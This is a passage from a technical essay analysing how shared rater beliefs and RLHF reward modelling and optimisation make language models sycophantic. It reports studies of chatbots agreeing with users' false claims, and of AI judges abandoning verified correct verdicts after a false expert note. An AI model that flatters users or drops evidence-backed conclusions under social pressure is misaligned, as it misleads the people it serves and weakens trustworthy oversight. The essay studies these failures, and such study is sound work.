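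Some of this preference for agreement is good judgement, because raters should prefer an answer that agrees with a valid claim. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was only slightly more likely than the rejected one to agree inappropriately, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference. But a claim's validity doesn't show how many people believe it, so a test of belief-driven rating would need to identify false claims that raters believe.

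Two other results suggest that people reward gentleness as well as agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a stronger preference for agreeable answers when the user seemed less open to disagreement. A user's openness shouldn't affect whether the rater believes the claim, although less open users may also make different kinds of claims. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

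Some preference data don't favour agreement with the user. In the pairs examined by *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Models trained on these pairs still became sycophantic, so sycophancy can develop without labels that openly reward it.

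### Three explanations for the same labels

All these analyses measure agreement with the view in the prompt. A rater might choose the agreeable answer because they share that view, want to be kind to the user, or have no firm opinion and take the user's word as evidence. Deferring to the user in this last case can be rational in the same way as relying on a prior.

Chatbot Arena voters write their own prompts, so the view in the prompt is often the voter's own. This is the closest these datasets come to recording a rater's belief, but a voter who picks an answer that agrees with them may simply enjoy being told they are right. HH-RLHF workers took the user's role and may have adopted the user's opinion along with it.

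To separate the explanations, researchers would have to ask raters how likely a claim is, then vary the user's opinion independently. The table shows how often a rater would prefer the answer affirming the goldfish myth if they cannot check anything and choose each answer in proportion to its posterior probability. The kind rater sides with the user 60% of the time, regardless of the rater's own beliefs, and the deferential rater treats the user as a witness who is right 60% of the time.

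| Rater | 80% sure of the myth: user believes it / user doubts it | 20% sure of the myth: user believes it / user doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Relies only on own belief | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% |
| Is only kind | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
| Combines own belief with deference | 86% / 73% | 27% / 14% |

A rater who combined their own belief with kindness to the user could produce exactly the same figures as the deferential rater, for the reason Little gives about motives and priors. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would need to change what raters are told. Telling them that the user will never see the answer should remove kindness but not deference. Telling them that users are right about such claims only half the time should remove deference but not kindness.

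Preference labels can reveal raters' beliefs only if the labels are stable enough to interpret. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who rated the same short greeting 10, 50 and 100. Ratings this inconsistent probably don't reflect any belief or preference.

### Studies that record people's views first

Few studies of AI answers use a similar design. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy and found that none of the studies in its sample measured how people perceive it.

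Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, recorded 200 people's opinions, and their confidence in them, on three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. Each person then discussed the questions with one of four versions of the same chatbot. One had no special instructions, two were told to be agreeable (one more strongly than the other), and an "objective" one was told to put accuracy first and disagree where appropriate.

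On a five-point scale, participants rated the objective version lower than the uninstructed one by 0.78 points for respect (95% interval 0.53 to 1.03), 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But in a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with 82% of its answers correct, compared with 60% for the uninstructed one.

The agreeable versions earned no more trust than the uninstructed one. This resembles Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, in which a source loses more trust by disagreeing than it gains by agreeing. But the uninstructed chatbot already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on benchmarks, so the agreeable versions had little room to seem more agreeable. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed the chatbot's tone along with its agreement, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed.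 They recorded each participant's opinion but compared ratings between versions of the chatbot, not between answers that did and didn't fit that opinion.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave an average trust score of 4.56 to a chatbot that opposed their views, 5.17 to one that reinforced them, and 5.49 to a balanced one. People therefore did not simply trust whichever chatbot agreed with them most. Two participants complained that the opposing chatbot changed its opinions, one of them after questioning it once, which is a good reason to distrust it whatever one believes.

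*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read about a conflict and saw an AI response that either took the user's side or reflected what most people thought. The researchers varied the style of the response separately. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), participants trusted the sycophantic models more and considered them less biased. People who believe they were in the right would expect an unbiased judge to say so, but they would also like to hear it. Ratings from people discussing their own conflicts therefore can't show whether they favoured an answer because they believed it or because they wanted it to be true.

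The largest samples come from politics. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people made 208,152 evaluations of chatbot answers to prompts from Reddit users. On average, liberals approved of the default answers more than conservatives did for every model except Grok. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), which recorded party identification beforehand, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. These differences must reflect something about the raters as well as the answers. But a person's party is a poor measure of how probable they think a particular claim is, and it reflects what they want as well as what they believe.

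*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) recorded the probabilities participants gave that people in photographs were over 21, before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.2%, but the AI was right 76.3% of the time. They would have been more accurate if they had always copied the AI, so on average they gave their first impressions too much weight. However, the study measured participants' beliefs, not how they rated the AI.

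None of these studies recorded how likely people thought a factual claim was to be true and then had them choose between answers that differed only in whether they affirmed the claim.

### AI judges

The AI judges that supply many preference labels can favour agreement because of how developers instruct them, whether or not they believe the claims they reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. The request did not mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on the judge's scores agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% when the rubrics favoured the opposite values.

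Researchers can measure an AI judge's prior more directly than a person's. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) estimates a model's prior from the probabilities the model assigns to the answers to a multiple-choice question. This method requires access to those probabilities.

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) instead planted a belief in four AI judges. The judges graded whether other AI agents had completed tasks, and could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge graded about 980 pieces of work three times, and the researchers took its majority verdict on each piece. The judges then graded the work three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed it and confidently reached the opposite of the judge's majority verdict. Automated checks established which verdicts were correct.

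| Judge | Correct without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

A false note overturned up to about 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In the worst combination of judge and dataset, it overturned 36 of 47.

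Some deference would have been rational, because the judges couldn't know that the note was false. Without it they were right 76% of the time, and a judge with that accuracy should usually defer to an expert who is right 90% of the time. All four judges also abandoned wrong verdicts more readily than correct ones, as they should if they had weaker evidence for the wrong ones.

This defence fails when a judge has already found decisive evidence. In one case, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. With the note, it made similar checks and acknowledged that they strongly indicated success, but failed the work with 70% confidence, writing "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence."

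The odds of success were 99 to 1 by the judge's own figures, before considering the expert. An expert who is right 90% of the time would reduce them to 11 to 1, which is still a 92% chance of success. To justify 70% confidence in failure, the expert would have to be right about 99.6% of the time, and the judge had no evidence of that. The 99% may have been overconfident, but 200 records are hard to miscount. The goldfish rater, by contrast, kept an 80% belief when a check that was only 70% reliable contradicted it.

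Brown and colleagues used three AI models, including Claude Opus 4.7 itself, to classify the harmful reversals by majority vote. In 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, as in the database case, the judge investigated much as before, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it. In other cases, judges searched less thoroughly or invented a reason. One marked down a text-editing script because two of its three macros were not "meaningful". The task had never required this, and although a strong prior can justify doubting the evidence, it can't justify making up a requirement.

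The judges also responded to wording in ways that are hard to justify. In tests on Sonnet 4.6, a note that an expert had found certain errors had two to three times the effect of a note that the expert had flagged them for checking. Across all four judges, a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work still overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts, although some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

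The two Claude judges showed more reversals when they had investigated longer. The basic model predicts that more checking makes a judge rely less on what it was told, but difficult cases may both take longer to investigate and leave more doubt.

The experiment measures deference to an authority more than reliance on one's own prior, because the judges did not already believe the planted note. It also tested pass-or-fail grading rather than preferences between answers. But an AI judge that labels chatbot answers sees a similar cue whenever the user's prompt contains an opinion.

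## How labels from many raters become a biased reward

A reward model learns from the labels of many raters, so one careless rater does little harm. This holds when the raters make different mistakes. If they share a false belief, adding more raters makes the wrong result more certain.

### Pooling votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if each voter is right more than half the time and voters err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. Suppose 25 raters each independently check the goldfish pair, with 70% reliability, and report only which answer the check favoured. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each rater's attention also lapses on one pair in ten, the majority will still be right about 97% of the time, because random errors mostly cancel out.

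A prior that all raters share does not cancel out across raters. In the table, all 25 raters believe each claim with 80% confidence, and 80% of the claims are true.

| How each rater labels | One rater correct, all claims | Majority of 25 correct, all claims | Majority of 25 correct, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the check alone | 70% | 98% | 98% |
| Picks in proportion to the posterior | 71% | 80% | 1% |
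| Picks the likelier answer | 80% | 80% | 0% |

Raters who pick the likelier answer are the most accurate individually, but pooling their labels doesn't help because they all give the same one. Pooling helps proportional raters a little, but when the claim is false, each is right only 29% of the time, so a larger group is more likely to get it wrong.

Keeping the raters apart would not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. In a version of Condorcet's theorem it describes that allows for such common causes, a very large group is right only about as often as the circumstances point its members towards the truth. A very large group of raters who grew up with the same sayings would therefore be right only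 about as often as those sayings are true.

The prior is useful information, but it should count only once. On the log-odds scale, it equals about 1.6 checks (1.39/0.85). A vote among 25 raters who all rely on the prior counts it 25 times. A developer who instead collected the 25 check results alone and added the prior once would accept the correction if at least 14 checks favoured it. This rule would be right about 98.6% of the time, slightly more often than a simple majority of the checks.

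Economists have studied a similar conflict between individual and group accuracy. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) describes a model by Austen-Smith and Banks in which voters share a prior, receive private signals and vote for whichever option then seems better. In their original paper, *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1996), Austen-Smith and Banks found that it is not rational for everyone to vote this way, even if they all want the better option to win.

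### Why agreement checks miss shared errors

Developers often judge label quality by how often raters agree. On the false claims in the table, two raters who report only their checks agree 58% of the time, and two proportional raters agree 59% of the time. These rates are too close for a developer to tell the groups apart, although the majority is nearly always right in the first group and nearly always wrong in the second. Raters who pick the answer they think is likelier agree every time, so they would look like the best annotators.

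When judges agree, the current label may be correct, or the judges may share a lasting bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI models, estimates both together. Shared errors also affect the choice of AI judges. *AltRA-Test* (2026) points out that these errors limit every test that uses human labels as the reference, because an AI judge that repeats people's mistakes will agree with their labels.

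AI judges share many errors with each other too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, set up ten judges by giving each of five open-weight models two different prompts. On 1,133 pairs of answers with trusted labels, the judges' errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n correlated ones is roughly

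n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which here is about 3.5. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

More capable judges were more accurate, but their errors were even more alike. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was still more accurate than that of a larger, more independent group. By the formula, the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right on 93.3% of pairs. A mixed group of eleven stronger and weaker judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and was right on 91.5%.

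A shared prior could produce correlations of this size. Across all the claims in the table, the errors of proportional raters would have a correlation of 0.22, so 25 of them would be about as informative as four independent raters. But Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause of the correlations they found, and shared training data is an obvious alternative explanation.

### From label frequencies to a reward gap

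A reward model doesn't take a majority vote. It turns the share of labels on each side into a difference between scores. Suppose raters prefer the affirming answer a fraction f of the time, and let d be its score minus the correcting answer's score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted preference for the affirming answer is

σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

Training looks for the d that minimizes the average loss

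−f log σ(d) − (1 − f) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − f, so the loss is smallest when σ(d) = f. Solving for d gives

d = log(f/(1 − f))

The learned score difference is therefore the log-odds of the label frequency. Proportional raters prefer the false goldfish answer 71% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.91 in its favour.

If the claim were true, the same raters would prefer the affirming answer 82% of the time, for a gap of 1.53. The raters' checks therefore do affect the reward, since affirming a false claim earns less than affirming a true one, but it still earns more than correcting the false claim. McCoy and Prelec point out that a 60% vote for an option may be evidence against it if 80% would have chosen it had it been right. Similarly, we should expect these raters to prefer the affirming answer 71% of the time if the claim is false. A Bradley–Terry fit does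 not account for this and gives the higher score to whichever answer wins more than half the time.

Random slips shrink the gap. If a rater chooses at random on a fraction s of pairs, f becomes

(1 − s)f + s/2

which always lies between f and one half. The gap therefore moves towards zero but never changes sign. The table shows the gap in favour of the false answer.

| How each rater labels | Gap without slips | Gap with slips on one pair in ten |
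|---|---|---|
| Reports the check alone | −0.85 | −0.75 |
| Picks in proportion to the posterior | +0.91 | +0.81 |
| Picks the likelier answer | No finite value | +2.94 |

Raters who always pick the likelier answer produce the largest gap. If they never slip, they all agree, and training would keep pushing the scores apart until something else stopped it. Even with slips, they are right on 77% of all claims, compared with 69% for proportional raters. A developer who hires raters for overall accuracy could therefore make the reward worse on the claims that those raters get wrong.

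More labels make the estimate of the gap more precise but don't remove the gap. With 1,000 independent labels from proportional raters, the estimate would usually fall within about 0.14 of 0.91. Raters who work under the same conditions may provide less information than the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, would be worth only about 48 independent raters, although nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters. The estimate could then easily be off by 0.6, but it would still centre on 0.91.

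Even a slight shift in raters' preferences changes the reward. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a change from 50% to 53% in the preference for one answer over another creates a reward gap of 0.12. This gap matters little for one pair of answers, but it can give a whole class of answers a consistent advantage if the same shift recurs across many prompts.

### Comparing many answers to one prompt

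A language model can affirm or correct the goldfish myth in many ways, and raters will like some versions more than others. Shapira and colleagues work out when agreeing answers will receive a higher average score. They consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. They then look at mixed pairs, which contain one answer of each kind, because only these comparisons can create a gap between the two groups. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is

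B = average of log[P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

where each pair counts in proportion to how often the base policy would produce its answers.

Their Theorem 4 shows that if some set of scores can reproduce the preferences exactly, the reward gap is positive if and only if B is positive. The proof uses the same reasoning as the goldfish calculation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, training matches every preference probability, so the score difference in each pair equals the log-odds of that preference. Averaging over the mixed pairs shows that B equals the reward gap.

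Because B averages log-odds, agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose nine in ten affirming answers about goldfish are plausible and beat a typical correction 65% of the time. The tenth adds that goldfish are a kind of plant, and wins only once in 500 comparisons. Affirming answers then win about 59% of comparisons overall, but

B = 0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × (−6.21) = −0.06

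The rare absurd answer scores so low that it outweighs the modest advantage of the others. To tell which side the reward favours, a developer therefore needs to know how decisive the preferences are as well as how often each side wins.

### When preferences do not fit the model

Sometimes no set of scores can reproduce the raters' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring answer a to answer c, plus those of preferring c to d, must equal those of preferring a to d. A group of raters can break this rule even if every member follows it, because when members score answers differently, their averaged preferences don't generally fit a single set of scores.

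Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which this reverses the result. Answers a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the user. Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time and c to b 64% of the time, so their preferences run in a circle. B is 0.32, largely because raters almost always prefer b to d. But the base policy produces b and c most often, and raters usually prefer c to b. The best-fitting reward model therefore gives c the highest score, and the correcting answers score 0.07 higher on average.

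Theorem 5 limits how far such a misfit can distort the gap. Let ε be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the raters' preference probabilities and those implied by the fitted scores. If all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

reward gap ≥ B − ε/(δ(1 − δ))

If B is 0.91 and every probability lies between 10% and 90%, the gap is certain to be positive when the fitted model is off by less than about 8 percentage points on average. In the circular example, the model is off by about 17 points and some preferences are very lopsided, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a positive gap.

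Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They used three public models with between 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human preferences. Each prompt was a factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The answers that sided with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

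The researchers had told the language model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. These instructions may also have changed the tone of its answers, so the reward models may have rewarded an encouraging style as well as agreement. The test doesn't show whether the original raters believed the wrong answers.

### Beliefs about what an agent can do

The reward can reflect what raters believe about the ability of the agent they are helping to train, as well as what they believe about the facts. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study these beliefs about ability in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In their main example, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one, so a rater's preference depends on how well they expect the car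 to drive after training.

Their model again uses a logistic rule:

P(first route preferred) = σ(α × (A₁ − A₂))

A₁ and A₂ measure how good the actions on each route are compared with the agent's usual behaviour, assuming the agent is as capable as the labeller believes. α measures how consistently the labeller picks the option that seems better.

In a simpler example, a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one leads to a second choice that either wins or loses 10 points. A labeller who expects the agent to choose correctly 80% of the time will value the risky action at 6 points and prefer it. If the trained agent chooses correctly only 30% of the time, the risky action is worth −4 points.

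Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a labeller's belief can reduce the agent's expected total reward. If the value it gives an action differs by δ from the value under the belief that would lead to the best trained agent, the reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. With γ at 0.9, a difference of 1 point lowers the total by at most 10 points. The proof assumes that labellers make no random errors and that the agent follows all their preferences.

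In simulations on a small grid with cliffs, a labeller's accurate beliefs about the agent's control sometimes led to better results than assuming it was perfect, but not always. An agent that moved at random half the time averaged −7.4 points when the labeller knew this and −8.5 when the labeller assumed perfect control. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it did better with a labeller who assumed perfect control (3.1 points) than with one who knew the truth (1.5).

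The researchers also tested whether such beliefs affect real labels. They showed people a video of a simulated car that either drove well or drifted across lanes and crashed. Participants then compared 15 pairs of other drives, all legal, with one drive in each pair faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from people who had seen no video. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. Still, a reward model trained on these labels would treat a difference in opinion about the car as a difference in the quality of the drives.

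### A popular error or agreement with the user

The raters in the earlier goldfish calculations preferred the myth of the three-second memory regardless of who asked the question, so training on their labels teaches the language model a popular error, not sycophancy. If a user wrote that the three-second memory was a myth, an answer that agreed with the user would score 0.91 lower than one that contradicted them.

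The reward model can learn to reward agreement itself only if the labels change with the user's opinion. Suppose some people are 80% sure of the myth and others are only 20% sure. Each person makes a check that is right 70% of the time, then chooses each answer with a probability equal to their posterior belief in it. The believers then prefer the false answer 71% of the time, and the doubters 18% of the time. The table shows how much more reward an answer gets for agreeing with the user than for disagreeing.

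| Who labels the answers | User believes the myth | User doubts the myth |
|---|---|---|
| Only believers | +0.91 | −0.91 |
| Believers and doubters equally, whoever the user is | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| Raters who share the user's view 75% of the time | +0.32 | +0.79 |
| The users themselves | +0.91 | +1.53 |

Agreeing with the user raises the reward on both kinds of prompt only in the last two rows, where the rater's belief is correlated with the user's. The reward model takes the prompt as well as the answer as input, so it can learn from such data to reward agreement with the user in general. Shapira and colleagues note that this can happen even when a dataset covers both sides of an issue, because the bias favours whatever view the prompt expresses. The language model may then agree with users about subjects on which the raters had no common belief.

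Their measure of sycophancy counts agreement only on prompts that state a false belief, so a model that had learned the goldfish myth would also score badly. To distinguish sycophancy from a learned error, a tester has to ask the same question with the opposite opinion or with no opinion.

Raters and users can share beliefs without being the same people. If 80% of the population believes the myth, a randomly chosen rater will share a randomly chosen user's view with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. The reward then favours the myth by 0.43 on every prompt. Agreeing with the user therefore raises the reward by 0.43 when the user believes the myth and lowers it by the same amount when the user doubts it. Believers write four-fifths of the prompts, so agreement raises the reward by 0.26 on average. If belief in the myth were evenly split, agreement would have no average advantage under random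 pairing.

True beliefs can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that training on a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement because the claims are valid, but still teach the model to associate agreement in general with reward.

### The author-coupling conjecture

The correlation should be strongest when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling, and they conjecture that it produces more sycophantic rewards and policies than labelling by independent raters. They expect this because of self-agreement. A person who states a misconception in the prompt will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, because they think it is true, while an independent rater may not share it.

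No study has tested the conjecture directly. The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets. Chatbot Arena's voters, who write their own prompts, favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims far more than the raters in HH-RLHF or Community Alignment did. The overall preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena also rose from 8 percentage points when the stakes were low to 16 when they were high, whereas in HH-RLHF it fell from 13 to 3.

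These differences fit the conjecture, but HH-RLHF shows the slightly stronger preference when all claims are taken together. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, any of which could explain the gaps.

To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers need several people's labels on the same pair of answers and a record of who gave each label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that such datasets are scarce. PRISM, for example, assigns one participant to each conversation, and HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators. MultiPref has four labels for each of its 10,461 pairs, two from crowdworkers and two from experts, but this design compares levels of expertise, not authors with other raters.

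Researchers could test directly whether self-agreement causes the bias by showing the same pair of answers to the prompt's author, a stranger who shares the author's belief and a stranger who doesn't. If it does, the like-minded stranger should choose much as the author does. If authors mainly enjoy hearing that they are right, they should favour the agreeing answer more than either stranger does, and hiring independent raters would help even if those raters share their beliefs.

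## How optimization amplifies a small reward gap

The proportional goldfish raters choose the false answer on 71% of pairs, which produces a reward gap of 0.91 in its favour. This gap only reflects the raters' preferences, but a language model trained to score well on that reward can give the false answer far more than 71% of the time.

### Reweighting the base policy

Training aims for a high average reward, minus 1/β times the KL divergence from the base policy. If the policy can take any form, this problem has an exact solution for each prompt, which Shapira and colleagues use as their starting point:

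optimized probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of exp(β × reward) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward.

To see why no policy does better, call this one π*. Taking logarithms of the formula expresses the reward in terms of π*, and substituting that into the training objective gives

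(1/β) × log Z − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty for differing from π*, which only π* avoids.

With two answers, dividing one probability by the other removes Z:

log-odds after = log-odds before + β × reward gap

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reward gap in place of the log-likelihood ratio. Setting β to 1 is like updating the base policy once on the raters' opinion, while setting it to 5 is like counting the same opinion five times.

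Suppose the base policy affirms the goldfish myth half the time. The table shows how often the optimized policy affirms it, for the gap of 0.91 and for the much smaller gap that results when raters choose the false answer only 53% of the time.

| β | Gap of 0.91 (71% of labels) | Gap of 0.12 (53% of labels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 71% | 53% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 5 | 99% | 65% |
| 25 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

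At β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split. A higher β exaggerates the split, and a high enough β turns even a slight majority into near-unanimity. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*: if 51% of raters prefer one answer and developers maximize the reward with no penalty, the model will always give that answer. They call the near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse".

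The match at β = 1 also depends on the base policy being evenly split. If the base policy already affirmed the myth 80% of the time, perhaps because the saying was common in its training text, the trained policy would affirm it 91% of the time at β = 1. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, which would make the policy match the raters' split whatever the base policy was. For the goldfish question, that would prevent amplification but leave the false answer at 71%.

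### The covariance rule

The same reweighting determines what happens to any behaviour, however many answers there are. Let g be 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues is

change in the average of g = covariance of g and exp(β × reward) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's answers. It is positive if answers that show the behaviour have a higher average weight than the rest, and negative if they have a lower one.

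If the behaviour is agreeing with the user, the covariance reduces to a comparison of two groups:

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the base policy's answers that agree, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of the agreeing and correcting answers. In the goldfish example, with the correction's reward set to 0 and β to 3, the weights are 15.4 and 1, and Z is 8.2. The share of agreeing answers rises by 0.25 × 14.4/8.2, or 44 percentage points, from 50% to 94%.

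The rule doesn't depend on why agreeing answers score well. Suppose the reward model adds one point for a warm tone and nothing for agreement, and 80% of affirming answers are warm compared with 40% of corrections. Affirming answers then score 0.4 higher on average, and at β = 3 their share rises from 50% to 65%. Their share cannot exceed two thirds, because strong optimization leaves only the warm answers, and a third of those are corrections. A positive gap can make nearly all answers affirming only if nearly all of the highest-scoring answers agree with the user.

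When β is small, exp(β × reward) is roughly 1 + β × reward, so the change depends only on average rewards:

change in agreement ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × reward gap

For the goldfish gap at β = 0.1, this approximation gives 2.3 percentage points, which matches the exact formula to one decimal place. At β = 3 it gives 68 points, which is impossible for a policy that starts at 50%. Theorem 2 therefore covers only weak optimization. If the covariance between agreement and reward is positive on average across a set of prompts, any optimization below some level of pressure increases agreement.

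### Choosing the best of N answers

In best-of-N sampling, an answer's weight depends on its rank, not on how much higher it scores. Let U be the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. That answer beats the other N − 1 samples with probability U^(N−1), and Theorem 3 follows from this:

change in the average of g = N × covariance of g and U^(N−1)

The proof assumes that no two samples tie for the highest score, so it doesn't cover the case where all affirming answers have one score and all corrections a lower one. We can work out that case directly. The user receives a correction only if all N samples are corrections. With four samples from an evenly split base policy, that happens 6% of the time, so the user sees the myth 94% of the time, the same as at β = 3. With seven samples, the user sees it 99% of the time.

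In this simplified case, a gap of 0.01 would have the same effect as a gap of 0.91. But real answers vary in quality within each group. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.91 would raise the false answer's share to only about 72% with four samples. Under the KL penalty, this variation would not change the result, because it multiplies both groups' average weights by the same factor.

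### When the shared belief is true

Optimization helps when the raters are right. If goldfish really forgot within three seconds, the same raters would produce a gap of 1.53 in favour of saying so, and optimization would remove the base policy's mistaken corrections. The next table covers all the claims that these raters believe with 80% confidence, 80% of which are true. The base policy again starts at 50% on every claim.

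| β | Affirms true claims | Affirms false claims | Correct overall | Share of errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 1 | 82% | 71% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 99% | 94% | 80% | 96% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 80% | Over 99% |

Optimization raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, so a developer who tests the model on a representative set of questions will see a large improvement. But nearly all the remaining errors are on claims that the raters wrongly believed. A rater with the same beliefs would object to few of the finished model's answers.

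### What limits or reverses the effect

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero if the base policy almost always gives the same answer. Shapira and colleagues' conclusion that there is effectively no amplification when the model is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user thinks, holds under moderate optimization pressure, but stronger pressure can change even a confident model's answers. A base policy that affirms the goldfish myth once in a thousand answers would do so 1.5% of the time at β = 3, 9% at β = 5 and 90% at β = 10.

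A model that is confident when asked a neutral question may be less confident once a user has expressed a view. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, including some that had only learned to predict text, on multiple-choice questions. Later training made the models more confident, increasing the typical lead of their preferred answer over the runner-up two- to twentyfold. Yet when a user replied to a correct answer by suggesting a wrong one, every version of OLMo 2 with this later training gave up even the answers it had been most confident in.

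Rare answers with extreme rewards can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose one correction in a hundred explains the goldfish evidence so well that raters prefer it to the affirming answer 96% of the time, which gives it a score of about 4. Other corrections still score 0 and affirming answers 0.91. The policy affirms the myth 62% of the time at β = 1, but only 17% at β = 2 and 1% at β = 3, because the weight on excellent corrections grows exponentially and overtakes the weight on all other answers. Best-of-N shifts towards these corrections much more slowly. Only one answer in 200 is an excellent correction, so it takes about 140 samples before the user is more likely than not to see one.

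Optimization can also increase agreement when the average gap is negative. In the earlier example, where one affirming answer in ten claimed that goldfish are plants, affirming answers had a slightly lower average score than corrections. Weak optimization therefore reduces agreement, but only while β is below about 0.03. The policy agrees 63% of the time at β = 1 and 85% at β = 3, because optimization quickly eliminates the absurd answer and then favours the plausible affirming answers. The average gap is therefore a reliable guide only under very weak optimization, and a developer who plans to optimize more strongly should look at which answers score highest.

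If the highest-scoring answers are corrections, stronger optimization reduces sycophancy. Raters who report only what their checks found produce a reward gap of −0.85, and the false answer's share falls to 7% at β = 3 and 1% at β = 5. Developers could also cancel a positive gap by subtracting a suitable penalty from the reward for agreement.

### Experiments on reward gaps and selection

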